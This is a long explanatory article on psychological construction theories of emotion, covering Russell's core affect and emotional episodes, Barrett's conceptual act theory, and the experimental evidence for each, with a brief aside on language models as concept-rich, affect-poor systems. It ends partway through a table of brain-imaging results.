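# Psychological construction theories of emotion and the role each gives to language

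## What psychological construction theories claim

Psychological construction theories share the claim that people put together fear, anger, sadness and other emotions from general processes that also go into remembering, perceiving and thinking. On this view, emotions are not basic units of the mind, and people usually construct them in an instant and without noticing. In most versions, the two main ingredients are a simple feeling (good or bad, keyed up or drowsy) and knowledge about kinds of emotion, which the person uses to make sense of that feeling. The main modern versions come from the psychologists James Russell, Lisa Feldman Barrett (who has held an earlier and a later theory), Kristen Lindquist and William Cunningham.

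All psychological construction theories reject the intuitive idea that each emotion word picks out one kind of thing in nature. Researchers have long debated this idea without settling it. Gross and Barrett (2011), in *Emotion Generation and Emotion Regulation*, found little agreement beyond the views that emotions involve experience, expressive behaviour and changes in the body, and that any model of the human mind has to include them.

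### Alice and the bear

In *Core Affect and the Psychological Construction of Emotion* (2003), Russell set out the problem through a character called Alice, who is strolling calmly through the woods when a wild bear steps into her path. She startles, yells, freezes and then runs. Anyone would readily call this fear. But Alice was also afraid when she first saw the film *Aliens*, even though she knew she was in no danger. She stayed in her seat, enjoyed herself and would have paid to see it again. She freezes when she is afraid of falling, squashes a spider that she fears but knows to be harmless, speeds to the airport when she is afraid of missing a flight, buys bonds when she is afraid that share prices will drop, and rings the doctor when she is afraid that her child is ill.

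What do these episodes share, apart from the word "fear", that episodes without fear lack? It can't be a pounding heart, because Alice may buy her bonds with a steady pulse, and her heart would pound just as hard if she were running for a bus. An unpleasant feeling comes closer, but she likes the film, and grief is unpleasant too. Perceiving a threat is perhaps the best candidate, but Alice knows that the threat in the film is not real.

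Russell concluded only that there may be no single scientific model that fits all cases of fear and only those cases. He did not conclude that Alice is never afraid. He kept "fear" as a folk concept, part of inherited common sense, and held that psychologists should study how it influences people. But he stopped using it to set the boundaries between scientific kinds.

### Three answers, and a fourth with a similar name

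Basic emotion theorists answer that Alice's fears have a common cause. They hold that a few emotions each have their own evolved mechanism and typical bodily pattern. *Putting Emotional Memories in Context* (West, Mulligan and Lindquist, 2026) gives the usual list as fear, disgust, anger, sadness, happiness and sometimes surprise. In most versions of the theory, the mechanism is a dedicated brain circuit that, when triggered, produces a feeling, a facial expression, a change in the body and an impulse to act. Alice's fear of the bear is the model case because it includes all of these. Her fear about share prices is harder to explain. *Reconstructing the Past* (Gendron and Barrett, 2009) describes the standard reply, which is that other processes, such as cultural rules about which emotions to show or further thinking after the fact, alter the output. This reply is reasonable, but the more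 of the pattern a theorist explains away, the weaker the pattern becomes as evidence that the same mechanism was at work.

Appraisal theorists explain Alice's emotion by what the event means to her. An appraisal is an evaluation of an event for such things as its bearing on one's goals, its cause and its controllability. Fear goes with appraising a situation as dangerous, and sadness with appraising something important as lost. This explains the bonds example much better, since danger calls for one action in the woods and another in the market. It can also explain the film example if something in Alice evaluates the monster as dangerous even though she knows it isn't, and modern appraisal theorists allow appraisals to be automatic and unconscious. They disagree about whether an appraisal causes the emotion or is part of it, and those who hold the second view come quite close to the construction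 theorists.

A construction theorist answers that Alice's fears need have nothing in common except that each fits a concept of fear well enough. According to Gendron and Barrett, construction theories differ from appraisal theories mainly in what the person interprets. Appraisal theorists say she interprets the situation, while most construction theorists say she interprets her own internal state and comes to understand it as being about the situation, or as caused by it. In the woods Alice feels a surge of distress and takes it as fear of the bear. At the cinema she feels another surge, which on this theory need not match the first, and her concept of fear is broad enough to include being scared by a film.

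Psychological construction is easily confused with social construction. In its strong form, social construction is the view that emotions are performances prescribed by a culture, so that being angry means knowing the local script for anger and acting it out. Barrett and Lida, in *Constructionist Approaches to Emotion in Psychology and Related Fields*, distinguish the two by the ingredients they propose for emotions. Social constructionists propose roles, values, beliefs and the way other people treat you, while psychological constructionists propose mental processes. Both agree that emotion categories can differ between cultures, but psychological constructionists hold that their ingredients correspond to biological systems that every human brain has.

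Gross and Barrett compared the four positions on ten questions. Four of the answers bring out the contrast:

| | Basic emotion theory | Appraisal theory | Psychological construction | Social construction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is universal? | The emotions | The appraisals | The ingredients | The influence of social context |
| What did evolution shape? | Specific emotions | Cognitive appraisals | The ingredients | Cultural and social structure |
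| How much does variation within an emotion matter? | It is a side effect | Depends on the model | It is central | It exists but is not central |
| What do other animals share with us? | Emotions | Some appraisals | Affect | No emotions |

Barrett is a party to the dispute, and someone else might have divided the theories differently. Van Heijst, Kret and Ploeger (2023), in *Basic Emotions or Constructed Emotions*, argue that the rivals are partly answering different questions. Basic emotion theorists concentrate on how emotions evolved, while Barrett's later theory deals more with what causes an emotion when it occurs, and the two sides largely agree about what emotions are good for. This reduces the disagreement, but the two sides still differ on a question about causes, namely whether one mechanism lies behind all of Alice's fears.

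### Core affect, interoception and concepts

Core affect is Russell's term for the simple feeling mentioned at the start. He defines it as a state of the nervous system that a person can feel, without reflecting on it, as a single blend of how good or bad she feels and how energized or drowsy she is. It can be pictured as a point on a map, with displeasure on the left, pleasure on the right, sleep at the bottom and frenzy at the top. The point moves throughout the day. Russell compares core affect to felt body temperature. You can notice how warm you are whenever you want, you could do so before you knew the word "hot", and you can't tell from the feeling alone what is warming you.

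Core affect alone is also not about anything. Alice can wake up uneasy with nothing to be uneasy about, whereas her fear in the woods is fear of the bear. Something must therefore be added to core affect before it becomes fear. Terror and rage are another reason to think so, since both can be very unpleasant and highly energized, which puts them at much the same spot on the map. West and colleagues therefore treat affect as necessary but not sufficient for an emotion.

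Interoception is the brain's sensing and modelling of the state of the body, including heartbeat, breathing and the gut. Barrett and Bliss-Moreau (2009), in *Affect as a Psychological Primitive*, trace core affect to changes inside the body, which the brain combines with information from the outside world. They compare core affect to a barometer and the feeling a person reports to its reading. Barrett has since changed her view of the order of construction. In her later theory, as Barrett and Lida present it, the brain computes pleasantness and arousal as summary features while it is making sense of the body's signals, rather than starting with them as raw material to interpret.

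A category is a group of things that someone treats as alike, and a concept is the stored knowledge that lets them do so. Barrett and Lida use a dandelion to show how much categorization depends on a person's purpose. The same plant is food in a salad, a weed in a lawn and a flower in a bouquet. An emotion concept is stored knowledge about a kind of emotion. The concept of fear would include what tends to cause fear, how it feels and what frightened people do. Categorization means treating one's present state or situation as an instance of such a concept. This seldom involves deliberation, and Alice does not consider whether "fear" is the right category when she faces the bear.

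The word "fear" can mean either a single instance, such as Alice's fear of a bear, or the whole category of fears. Barrett and Lida blame much of the misunderstanding in the field on this ambiguity. A construction theorist can accept that Alice's fear has a definite bodily pattern and still deny that the category has one.

### What construction theorists agree on

The theories differ in detail, but they commonly claim that emotions vary within each category, that general-purpose systems produce them, and that they emerge from how those systems interact.

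Everyone accepts that instances of an emotion vary to some degree. Construction theorists treat this variation as part of what the emotion is, while others treat it as noise around a true pattern. An angry person may shout, cry, freeze or laugh, depending on what she is trying to achieve and the state of her body. Barrett and Lida take their model from Darwin, who saw a species as a population of differing individuals with no ideal specimen. The average of such a population need not describe any member of it, just as no American household in 2020 had the average size of 2.53 people.

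Barrett (2015), in *Ten Common Misconceptions about Psychological Construction Theories of Emotion*, reports that statistical classifiers can tell emotions apart by bodily measurements, but that the patterns that work in one study do not replicate in another, even with the same stimuli and methods. This is some evidence against a fixed bodily signature for each emotion. It is weaker evidence for construction in particular, because an appraisal theorist who expects the body to respond to the demands of the situation would predict much the same result. Researchers may also have failed to find a signature so far because they measured the wrong things.

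Psychological construction theories hold that emotions arise from general-purpose systems, not from a separate mechanism for each emotion. The ingredients of Alice's fear also make up her other emotions and, as Gendron and Barrett put it, the states that people call thoughts, beliefs and memories. These theories still treat emotions as biological. Construction theorists expect something in Alice's brain to differ between her fear of the bear and her fear for her savings, and they expect fear and anger to draw on the same systems. If neuroscientists found a circuit that was active in all of Alice's fears and at no other time, that would be strong evidence against these theories.

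Emergence means that the whole has properties its parts lack. For example, neither agitation nor knowing what fear is amounts to fear, but the two in the right relation might. Psychological construction theorists agree less about emergence than their shared label suggests. Gross and Barrett place theorists who think an emotion is more than the sum of its ingredients at one end of the family, and those who think it is nothing more than its ingredients at the other. Some of the latter drop the concept of emotion altogether and study the ingredients. This difference directly affects what to say when an ingredient is missing.

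Psychological construction theories hold that emotions are constructed but real. Critics have read the theories as saying that emotions are illusions or arbitrary groupings, and Barrett accepts part of the blame because she and Russell had both used visual illusions as analogies. She replies that a perceiver's past experience contributes to every perception. If that made fear an illusion, everything anyone sees would also be an illusion.

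### Where the idea came from

Gendron and Barrett trace psychological construction to the nineteenth century. Wilhelm Wundt described emotions as compounds of simple feelings and ideas, by which he meant revivals of past experience. William James, whose example of the bear Russell borrowed, argued that the bear sets off bodily changes and that the feeling of those changes is the emotion. Later writers often classed James as a basic emotion theorist. Gendron and Barrett think this is a mistake, with good reason, since he rejected special brain centres for emotion and denied that anger has any one set of bodily symptoms.

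In 1962 Stanley Schachter and Jerome Singer injected volunteers with adrenaline and proposed that an emotion is general, unexplained arousal plus an interpretation of it. Later experimenters could not replicate their results, according to *Schachter and Singer (1962)*, a page of notes to Barrett's book *How Emotions Are Made*, so the study is more a precursor of the theories than evidence for them. George Mandler introduced the term "constructionism" to emotion research in 1984, and Russell introduced psychological construction as a distinct approach in 2003.

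### A system rich in concepts and poor in affect

Once a theorist has divided emotion into ingredients, we can ask about something that has plenty of one and hardly any of another. An example would be an artificial system that can read the story of Alice and the bear and say that she is afraid. It could predict that she will run, explain how this fear differs from her worry about share prices, and see why the film is a puzzling case. But it would have no heartbeat to sense, no body to keep alive, and no state that works like Alice's core affect, her continuous sense of how well or badly things are going, which affects whatever else she is doing.

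This is a concept-rich, affect-poor system, meaning one that represents and uses emotion concepts well but has little or nothing like core affect. Language models are the obvious candidates because they learn from enormous quantities of human writing, much of it about people's feelings. Whether any actual model fits the description is an open question, and the answer may differ between models. The definition also leaves open whether the system uses its concepts only to interpret Alice or applies them to its own states as well. This difference matters to a theorist who thinks that emotions come from categorizing one's own condition.

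## Russell: core affect and emotional episodes

People use the word "fear" for both a set of events and someone's recognition that those events amount to fear. Russell separated the two in his 2003 framework. When the bear appears, Alice's feelings change, her body prepares for action and she runs. He thought that psychologists could explain these events without mentioning fear, and that the concept of fear comes in only when someone categorizes what is happening.

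Russell reached this view in stages. In 1980 he published a map of feelings with two dimensions, pleasure and arousal. In a 1999 paper, he and Barrett introduced "core affect" as the name for what the map describes and distinguished it from full emotional episodes. Russell told the philosopher Andrea Scarantino, in *An Interview With Andrea Scarantino* (2016), that the paper gave them a chance to connect the map with his research on emotion concepts. By 2003 he accepted that the map alone couldn't explain how fear, anger, jealousy and shame differ.

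### The evidence for two dimensions

Researchers who asked people to rate their moods had usually concluded that there were six to twelve independent kinds of feeling, such as sadness, anxiety and elation. Russell (1980), in *A Circumplex Model of Affect*, argued that two dimensions capture most of the differences between feelings, and that words for feelings form a circle when plotted on them. The circle runs anticlockwise from pleasure (0°) through excitement (45°), arousal (90°), distress (135°), displeasure (180°), depression (225°), sleepiness (270°) and relaxation (315°).

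Russell began by asking 36 students to arrange eight such words in a circle, with opposites facing each other. Ten of them produced exactly the order he had predicted. A student who knew which words were opposites but otherwise guessed would have had a one in 24 chance of producing that order, so luck would account for only one or two of the ten. Another 34 students, none of whom had taken a psychology course, sorted 28 words into groups by similarity. Russell then plotted the words in spaces of one to six dimensions, placing words close together if the students had often grouped them together. The error of fit fell from .288 with one dimension to .073 with two, but only to .053 with three, which suggests that two are enough. When he plotted the same words using people's ratings of how pleasant and how aroused each state is, he got almost the same map.

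How people think about words for feelings may not match how they feel, so Russell had 343 students rate how accurately each of 518 adjectives described how they had felt so far that day. Across the 28 words he analysed, two dimensions accounted for 45.8% of the variation, and the next three added only 13.1%. Some of the remainder is noise, because ratings of single words are not very reliable, but the smaller dimensions may still matter. When Russell extracted five dimensions, "angry" and "annoyed" formed one, while "afraid" was grouped with "alarmed" and "astonished" in another. Fear and anger are close together on the two-dimensional map, and the difference between them appeared only when he added dimensions.

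The best reason to add a third dimension is that pleasure and arousal alone don't distinguish fear from anger. Russell had used a third dimension, dominance, in earlier work with his adviser, Albert Mehrabian. It might well separate the two emotions, since a frightened person typically feels overpowered and an angry person often doesn't. Russell replies that dominance concerns a person's power relative to her circumstances, whereas pleasure and arousal describe her internal state. She can feel bad for no reason, but to feel overpowered she must feel overpowered by something. He told Scarantino that the map of pleasure and arousal leaves out dominance and other dimensions, and that it captures an important part of an emotion but not the whole. This reply is fair if other parts of the theory can explain how fear and anger differ. But it depends on how he defines affect, and a researcher who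 defined it differently could reasonably use more dimensions.

Researchers have also disputed whether pleasure and displeasure are opposites, as the map assumes, because some had found only a weak correlation between them. Russell and Carroll reviewed the evidence and concluded that they are opposites. They say that David Watson and Auke Tellegen, who had proposed a rival pair of dimensions, also endorsed this view.

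Another worry is that research on the map relies heavily on words. Russell answered in 2003 that words are only a means of reporting the state, and pointed to other kinds of evidence, such as the finding that photographs and recorded sounds change the strength of the startle reflex according to how pleasant or unpleasant they are. Barrett's *Feelings or Words?* reports three studies that examined the worry directly, using people who differ in how much their reports emphasize pleasantness or arousal. She found some evidence that these differences reflect how people organize the vocabulary of emotion, but her results were also consistent with the ratings reflecting people's feelings. So the map probably describes more than English usage, though self-reports can't fully separate feelings from the use of emotion words.

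### Affective quality and attributed affect

Russell built his framework from two basic elements, or "primitives". One is core affect, which he chose because it can occur without being about anything. A person has exactly one core affect at any time. Its causes include hormones, illness, the time of day and the accumulated stress of a week at work. She has no direct access to how these causes operate, so she can only infer why she feels as she does.

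The other primitive is the perception of affective quality, which is the capacity of a thing or event to change core affect. When the bear upsets Alice, the affective quality belongs to the bear and the change in core affect to Alice. Perceiving affective quality means estimating how the thing would change one's core affect. The estimate can be "cold", meaning that core affect doesn't change. Russell's example is a depressed patient who admits that a sunset is beautiful but whose mood doesn't lift. Healthy people also do this constantly. For example, someone can read "car crash" and "delicious meal" in two seconds and know how bad or good each is without feeling much.

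Russell gave further reasons for keeping the two primitives apart. People have a single core affect but can perceive many affective qualities at once, such as those of a boring friend and a joyous tune. He suggested, but had not tested, that mixed feelings may arise in this way. The two can also move in opposite directions. For example, the more delicious a meal looks, the worse it feels to go without it. However, Russell says that the perception of affective quality depends on core affect both historically and logically. The patient can presumably judge the sunset coldly because sunsets once moved her, or because she knows how they move other people.

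Core affect and affective quality come together in attributed affect, for which Russell set three conditions:

1. The person's core affect changes.
2. There is an object, which may be a person, thing, event or state of affairs, and may be imaginary.
3. The person attributes the change to that object.

Each condition is necessary, and together they are sufficient. The depressed patient does not meet the first. Russell quotes a woman who cried for about ten hours and then had no idea what was bothering her. Her core affect had changed, but she had found no object to attribute it to, so she was in a mood until she found one.

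Attribution is usually automatic and can be wrong. Someone who is already cheerful may credit a mediocre song with her good mood and overrate it. Attribution also seems to influence which emotion people report. In an experiment by Roland Neumann that Russell describes, a preliminary task inclined people to look for causes either in themselves or in the outside world. The task influenced whether they felt guilt or anger in the same ambiguous situation. Attributed affect is much broader than emotion and includes liking a new tune and feeling uncomfortable in the heat.

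### Alice's encounter, step by step

Before the bear appears, Alice is strolling calmly, so her core affect is in the lower right of the map, mildly pleasant and low in arousal. In the 1980 study, "calm" fell at 316°. The bear's appearance is the antecedent event. Alice perceives it as upsetting, and her core affect moves to the upper left, almost exactly the opposite side of the circle, where the 1980 scheme puts distress at 135°. Russell thinks this movement may begin before she consciously recognizes the bear.

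Alice attributes her distress to the bear. Because her sudden distress and the bear are both so obvious, she does this without deliberation, and she now has an attributed affect. She also keeps appraising the situation, judging how close the bear is and whether she can get away. Her distress influences these judgments because it makes unpleasant information easier to notice and remember.

Russell thought that Alice then chooses a goal and forms a plan, as she would in calmer circumstances, though very quickly and perhaps badly. Her arousal adds speed and vigour to her actions. If hiding or getting help looked better than running, she would do that instead. Common sense treats running away as what fear makes people do, but Russell doubted that evolution could have supplied such a long sequence of actions ready-made, because running from a bear has to suit the ground, the distance and the places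 to hide.

Russell explains the changes in her heart and face partly by core affect and partly by what she is doing or getting ready to do. Her eyes might widen, for example, because she needs to see the bear better. He cites research in which heart rate rose when people faced a frightening stimulus that they could escape and fell when they could not. This difference is hard to explain if fear has a single bodily pattern, but makes sense if the body is preparing for whatever the person can do next.

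Meanwhile Alice has a sense of urgency and confusion, and much of what she does feels beyond her control. She may also notice that she is afraid, which Russell calls emotional meta-experience. This can lead to emotion regulation, in which she tries to control herself because she has recognized her state as fear, for instance by acting braver than she feels. Later, still upset, she expects a hug from her husband to be comforting. She has perceived the affective quality of the hug, but her core affect is still in the upper left.

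This order is typical, but in some episodes components are missing or come in a different order. For example, a person may feel distress before she meets the thing she blames for it. The components also overlap and influence one another.

### Why Russell posits no binding mechanism

Russell explained each component of Alice's fear, including her distress, racing heart and running, by the bear, core affect, perceived affective quality and ordinary processes such as planning. In the traditional account, the bear causes fear, and fear causes these components. Russell did not treat fear as a cause, so he could not say that Alice ran because she was afraid. He also did not posit a mechanism to tie the components together, because he thought they did not form a fixed package.

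Russell's main evidence is that the components are only loosely correlated. He quotes a review by Margaret Bradley and Peter Lang, which found that when people face something they say they fear, their reported distress, avoidance and bodily arousal seldom share more than 10 to 15% of their variance. James Averill found that angry people attacked someone physically only 10% of the time, and verbally about half the time. Rainer Reisenzein studied surprise, using methods meant to address criticisms of earlier research, and found mostly low to moderate correlations. Feeling surprised correlated at .46 with looking surprised and at .78 with judging an event to be unexpected. The stronger correlation fits Russell's view that people base the feeling partly on the judgment.

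Russell argues that emotions look like packages because people think of the cases in which all the components occur together. When they think of fear, they think of a bear in the woods and forget the many episodes in which only a few of the components occur. He compares this to poker. A shuffled deck sometimes yields a flush, but nobody supposes that the deck contains a mechanism for producing flushes. Players notice a flush because the rules give it a special status, and they might overlook a hand made up entirely of even numbers.

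Russell also compares emotions to constellations. People once thought constellations were powerful entities. Astronomers now regard the Big Dipper as a group of stars that happen to form a pattern when seen from Earth, and other cultures have grouped the stars differently. The stars are real, and anyone can learn to see the pattern, but the Big Dipper doesn't explain anything the stars do. In Russell's view, Alice's distress and running really happen, and together they resemble what people call fear, but fear isn't a separate thing that caused them.

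Both comparisons exaggerate how separate the components are, as Russell concedes about the poker example. Alice's distress directs her attention to the bear, and her running changes the demands on her heart, whereas the stars in a constellation don't affect one another's positions. Russell's 2003 diagram showed no links between components, although the text allowed for them. In 2009, he included such links by describing psychological construction as an umbrella term for the processes that produce the components, the processes that produce associations among them, and the categorization of the resulting pattern.

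The weak correlations are fairly strong evidence against a mechanism that reliably produces a whole package. They are weaker evidence against a mechanism whose effects other processes can suppress, and poor measurement would also weaken the correlations. Russell replied by appealing to parsimony, arguing that if separate processes can explain the episodes, basic emotion theorists have to show that something more is needed. He allowed that distinctive bodily and facial patterns for particular emotions remained a viable but unconfirmed hypothesis.

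### Where concepts and words come in

Concepts enter Russell's account when an observer compares the components with a script, which is a mental outline of a typical case of an emotion. The script for fear would include a danger, distress and an attempt to get away, in roughly that order. The observer may be Alice, another hiker who sees her run, or a psychologist watching a recording, and these observers may disagree. An emotional episode is an event that resembles the script well enough to count as a case of the emotion, and a prototypical episode resembles it very closely.

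Russell says that a prototypical episode of fear exists whether or not anyone observes it. If Alice is alone and too busy running to think about her state, her distress and flight still fit the English concept of fear. The concept is the standard for counting them as fear, but it doesn't help produce them. For the same reason, Russell can say that toddlers and other animals have most of the components of a fear episode without ever perceiving themselves as afraid.

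Emotional meta-experience is different because a concept is part of it. On Russell's account, Alice perceives that her distress, her behaviour and the bear together resemble her script for fear, rather than naming a sensation of fear that was already there. Like other perceptions, this one can be mistaken. For example, a man may sincerely deny that he is jealous when any outsider would say he is.

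People who speak different languages may have different scripts, and so may have different meta-experiences. Russell recounts the case of a Tahitian man whose wife and children had left him to live on another island. He felt "not good" and had no energy. The anthropologist Robert Levy thought he was sad about his loss, but Tahitian has no word for "sad", and the man thought he was ill and sought medicine. He and Levy largely agreed about his core affect but disagreed about its cause and about what kind of state it was.

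It is only an anecdote, as Russell says, and it doesn't show that the missing word made the difference. The man might have lacked the concept as well as the word, or had the concept and preferred to see himself as ill. Russell usually writes about mental categories that words express, and he says that differences in vocabulary suggest but do not prove differences in concepts. He therefore gives language a limited role. It helps determine which categories people have, and through these it influences how they experience and regulate their emotions. Core affect, attributed affect and running from a bear require neither words nor emotion concepts.

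### Is core affect necessary for an emotion?

Two of Russell's claims are hard to reconcile. He says that core affect is at the heart of every emotionally charged event and makes the event "hot", or emotional. But he also says that an episode can resemble a script in many ways, so no single component is necessary for it to count as fear. Core affect would then seem to be unnecessary too.

In a note to his 2009 article, Russell addressed the conflict by writing that core affect is central to the prototypes of some emotions but not necessary to every case of them. There can be fear without arousal, as when someone contemplates a distant danger, and fear without displeasure, as in thrill seeking. He regarded these as mediocre or borderline cases. The table applies this to Alice, with her worry about share prices as the distant danger.

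| Alice's situation | Place on the map | How well it fits "fear" |
|---|---|---|
| Strolling before the bear appears | Lower right: pleasant, low arousal | Not fear |
| Facing the bear | Upper left: unpleasant, high arousal | Prototypical |
| Enjoying *Aliens* | Upper right: pleasant, high arousal | Borderline |
| Worrying calmly that share prices may fall | Lower left: unpleasant, low arousal | Borderline |

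These examples are not enough to establish the general claim. Alice has some core affect in all of them, since everyone always does, but in the borderline cases she lacks the particular combination of displeasure and high arousal typical of fear. The two claims could be reconciled if every human emotional episode involves core affect but no particular value of it is necessary for the episode to count as fear.

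Under Russell's rule for membership, even an episode with no core affect could in principle count as fear if enough of its other components matched the script, although by his own account it would be cold. In 2009 he noted that scientists could redefine fear to make core affect necessary, but he didn't recommend it, in keeping with his treatment of "fear" as a folk concept.

Russell has continued to hold that no feature defines an everyday emotion concept. He told Scarantino that not even core affect does, though he also said it gives emotional episodes their heat. In *Psychological construction of episodes called emotions*, Russell (2021) again described each emotion word as covering a varied cluster of events with unclear boundaries and no single cause. In a summary of his research, Russell (2022) repeated that no feature of an emotion script is necessary or sufficient. But by 2016 he no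 longer insisted on prototypes and was content to let cognitive psychologists work out the structure of emotion concepts, provided they didn't return to strict definitions. He had also become more interested in combining his theory with its rivals, and Agnes Moors later attempted to merge it with appraisal theory.

It remains unclear whether something that had never had any core affect could have fear. Under Russell's rule, its states could count as fear if they resembled the script for fear closely enough in other ways, but his account of what makes an event emotional suggests that they would lack the most important part. His examples can't settle this because they are all about people, who always have some core affect.

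## Barrett's conceptual act theory

For Russell, Alice's encounter with the bear can be a case of fear whether or not anyone recognizes it as one. Barrett, who had helped develop the idea of core affect, came to give concepts a larger role. In *Solving the Emotion Paradox* (2006), she proposed that people have an emotion only when they categorize core affect using their knowledge of emotions. She called this categorization a conceptual act.

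The paradox in her title is that people feel sure they know when they are angry, sad or afraid, yet a century of research has produced no measurement that shows which of these emotions someone is having. Barrett saw two possible explanations. Each emotion might have a biological blueprint that better experiments would eventually find, or there might be no blueprints, because people make distinct emotions by categorizing feelings that are much less distinct. She chose the second and concluded that asking people may be the only way to learn whether they are experiencing an emotion.

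### Do emotions have distinct patterns?

If a single mechanism produced the typical signs of fear, those signs should occur together and differ from the signs of anger. In 2006, Barrett found little evidence that they do. John Cacioppo and colleagues had pooled the results of many studies in a meta-analysis and found that bodily responses and facial muscle activity differ between pleasant and unpleasant states, but not reliably among anger, sadness and fear. In 2018, Erika Siegel and colleagues published a meta-analysis of autonomic responses, such as changes in heart rate and sweating, and again found no pattern that clearly separated one emotion from another.

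Different measures also correspond more closely for affect than for particular emotions. In one study that Barrett cites, correlations between facial behaviour and reported feelings of anger and sadness ranged from .34 to .52. In another, correspondences between measures of pleasantness and intensity ranged from .76 to .90. The two studies used different methods, so this comparison is rough.

Fear at first seemed to be an exception in brain imaging studies. Two early meta-analyses found no consistent brain activity for anger, sadness, disgust or happiness, but both linked fear to the amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain. The link appeared in about 60% of the studies. Barrett suggested that the amygdala responds to novelty or uncertainty, which frightening pictures tend to involve. She pointed out that surprised faces activate part of it about as much as frightened faces do.

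Lindquist, Barrett and others carried out a larger meta-analysis in 2012. *Basic Emotions in Human Neuroscience* explains that, for each small area of the brain, they compared the activity associated with one emotion with the average for the others. Every area that responded to one basic emotion also responded to at least one other. *Grounding emotion in situated conceptualization* (Wilson-Mendenhall, Barrett and colleagues, 2011) reports that, in Lindquist's meta-analytic work, amygdala activity rose significantly in every emotional state examined except the experience of fear, although it did rise when people perceived fear in others.

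This is good evidence against the idea that each emotion has its own brain area, but much weaker evidence against the idea that each has a distinctive pattern spread over many areas, because the 2012 method examined one area at a time.

### What a pattern would show

Other researchers have looked for such patterns with classifiers, programs that learn to sort cases by combining many measurements. A classifier may succeed even if no single measurement distinguishes the cases. Philip Kragel and Kevin LaBar reported in 2013 that patterns of autonomic activity can distinguish emotions, and Karim Kassam and colleagues reported the same for brain activity. *A Bayesian Model of Category-Specific Emotional Brain Responses* (Wager, Kang and colleagues, 2015), which Barrett co-wrote, presents a summary map of brain activity for each emotion. So she doesn't deny that classifiers can find differences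 between emotions.

Barrett (2014), in *The Conceptual Act Theory*, replied that a pattern that distinguishes emotions is not necessarily an essence, a feature that all cases of an emotion share and that makes them cases of it. A classifier may have learned only what distinguished the instances of fear and anger produced in one experiment. This would explain the failures to replicate bodily patterns, Kragel and LaBar's among them, and why the brain activity patterns in her own group's meta-analysis did not match Kassam's. She added that even highly abstract concepts have characteristic patterns of brain activity, so a pattern for fear would not show that fear is innate.

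Barrett is right that a successful classifier does not reveal an essence. But the mismatches could also come from noise or differences in measurement, so they do not by themselves show that the emotions varied. Her further claim that classifier studies support her theory seems too strong. If she can accept both a classifier that works and one that fails in the next laboratory, these studies do little to test her theory. She does accept that a dedicated brain circuit for each emotion, inherited and shared with other animals, would refute it.

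### How categorization makes an emotion

Barrett explains her theory by comparing emotion to colour. Wavelengths of light form a continuum, but people see bands of colour, and she argues that learned concepts help determine where the bands fall. An English speaker would call light of 450 nanometres blue. Turkish has separate words for blue and dark blue, and a Turkish speaker would see this light as dark blue. Speakers of Berinmo, a language of Papua New Guinea, would group it with what English speakers call green. In the same way, core affect changes continuously, and people use concepts to divide it into anger, sadness and fear.

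Russell thought of an emotion concept as a script for a typical case. Barrett instead holds that people have a varied collection of memories of occasions when they or someone else called a state "anger", with no single script for it. The brain draws on this collection to put together a situated conceptualization, a version of the concept tailored to the present situation. It might include yelling and speeding up for anger on the highway, and sitting quietly for anger in a boardroom.

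To explain how knowledge could change someone's heart rate, Barrett relies on the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou's theory that using a concept partly re-creates the perceptions, movements and bodily states that went with earlier examples of it. In one brain-imaging study, reading the words "kick", "pick" and "lick" activated areas that control the leg, arm and head. If emotion concepts work like this, a person who categorizes her state as anger is partly re-enacting her earlier anger, including its effects on her body. But this claim goes well beyond the finding about verbs, and Barrett acknowledged in 2006 that she had no direct evidence for her model.

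Wilson-Mendenhall and colleagues describe what might happen to someone who is lost in the woods at night:

1. A situated conceptualization of fear becomes active, usually without any deliberation.
2. Her core affect becomes very unpleasant, which at first inclines her to freeze.
3. Her arousal then rises, giving her energy to search her memory and her surroundings for the way back.
4. Noises in the forest begin to sound threatening.

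If she were instead stumbling through a presentation at work, another conceptualization of fear might focus her attention on her supervisor and make the supervisor's face look disappointed.

Barrett thinks the process is less orderly than the numbered steps suggest. In her view, affect and conceptual knowledge operate at the same time, and each limits how the brain can interpret the other, much as the across and down answers in a crossword limit each other until they all fit. The result is a single experience that is about something, such as anger at a colleague, and that prepares the person to act.

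The two influences are not always equally strong. When a driver cuts you off, your core affect may change so fast that you react first and categorize your state afterwards, if at all. When an experimenter asks you to remember a frightening event, your concept of fear may override how you were feeling before. The first case is awkward for the theory because it looks like a sudden fright, but under the theory it is only a change in core affect and some behaviour until you categorize it. By 2014 Barrett was describing categorization as automatic, continuous and obligatory, usually in the form of prediction, which leaves less room for uncategorized frights. Gendron and Barrett (2018) use a new name for the theory, the theory of constructed emotion.

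### Indirect evidence from faces and self-reports

Some of the evidence that Barrett offered in 2006 concerns how people see emotion in others. Jamin Halberstadt and Paula Niedenthal showed people faces that blended two expressions, such as happiness and anger, while bringing one of the two concepts to mind. Participants later remembered the faces as closer to that concept. This suggests that emotion concepts influence how people encode a face, but it does not show that they also influence people's own emotions.

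Barrett's research on "emotional granularity" examines how finely people distinguish their own feelings. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, one student said that she had felt terrible sadness and then anger, because she couldn't do anything with the sadness. Another mentioned anger, confusion and fear, but said that mostly she had just felt really bad. When people report their feelings over several weeks, some consistently distinguish between emotions, as the first student did. Others, like the second, use "angry" and "sad" to mean little more than "unpleasant".

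A basic emotion theorist would say that both students had distinct emotions and that one described them better. Barrett replies that this assumes the distinct emotions existed, which no independent measure can confirm. On her account, the second student may have categorized her core affect less precisely and so had a less specific experience. Self-reports alone can't decide between these explanations.

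### Fear in the woods and fear at work

Researchers usually study fear by using physical threats, such as snakes. *Situating emotional experience* (Wilson-Mendenhall, Barrett and Barsalou, 2013) points out that in everyday life people often fear what others will think of them. In a 2011 brain-imaging experiment, Wilson-Mendenhall and colleagues compared fear and anger in both kinds of situation. If people construct each emotion to suit the situation, fear of injury and fear of embarrassment should involve partly different brain activity.

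The researchers wrote 60 short scenarios, and 20 participants practised imagining them vividly before entering the scanner. Half the scenarios involved physical danger that the participant had carelessly brought on herself, such as getting lost on a run at dusk. The other half involved social threat that someone else had caused, such as having to give a presentation when colleagues had not done their share of the work. In each scenario the participant could plausibly feel either fear or anger. After listening to a scenario, she heard the word "fear", "anger", "observe" or "plan" and rated how easily she could have that experience in the situation.

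The researchers also presented each scenario twice with no word after it. These 120 trials let them separate the brain's response to the word from its response to the scenario. They then calculated how much of the activity that followed each word was specific to one type of situation. The table gives the results as percentages of the active voxels, the small units of volume that a scanner measures.

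| Word | Active only after physical danger | Active only after social threat |
|---|---|---|
| Fear | 53% | 40% |
| Anger | 32% | 27% |
| Plan | 21% | 12% |
| Observe | 11% | 17% |

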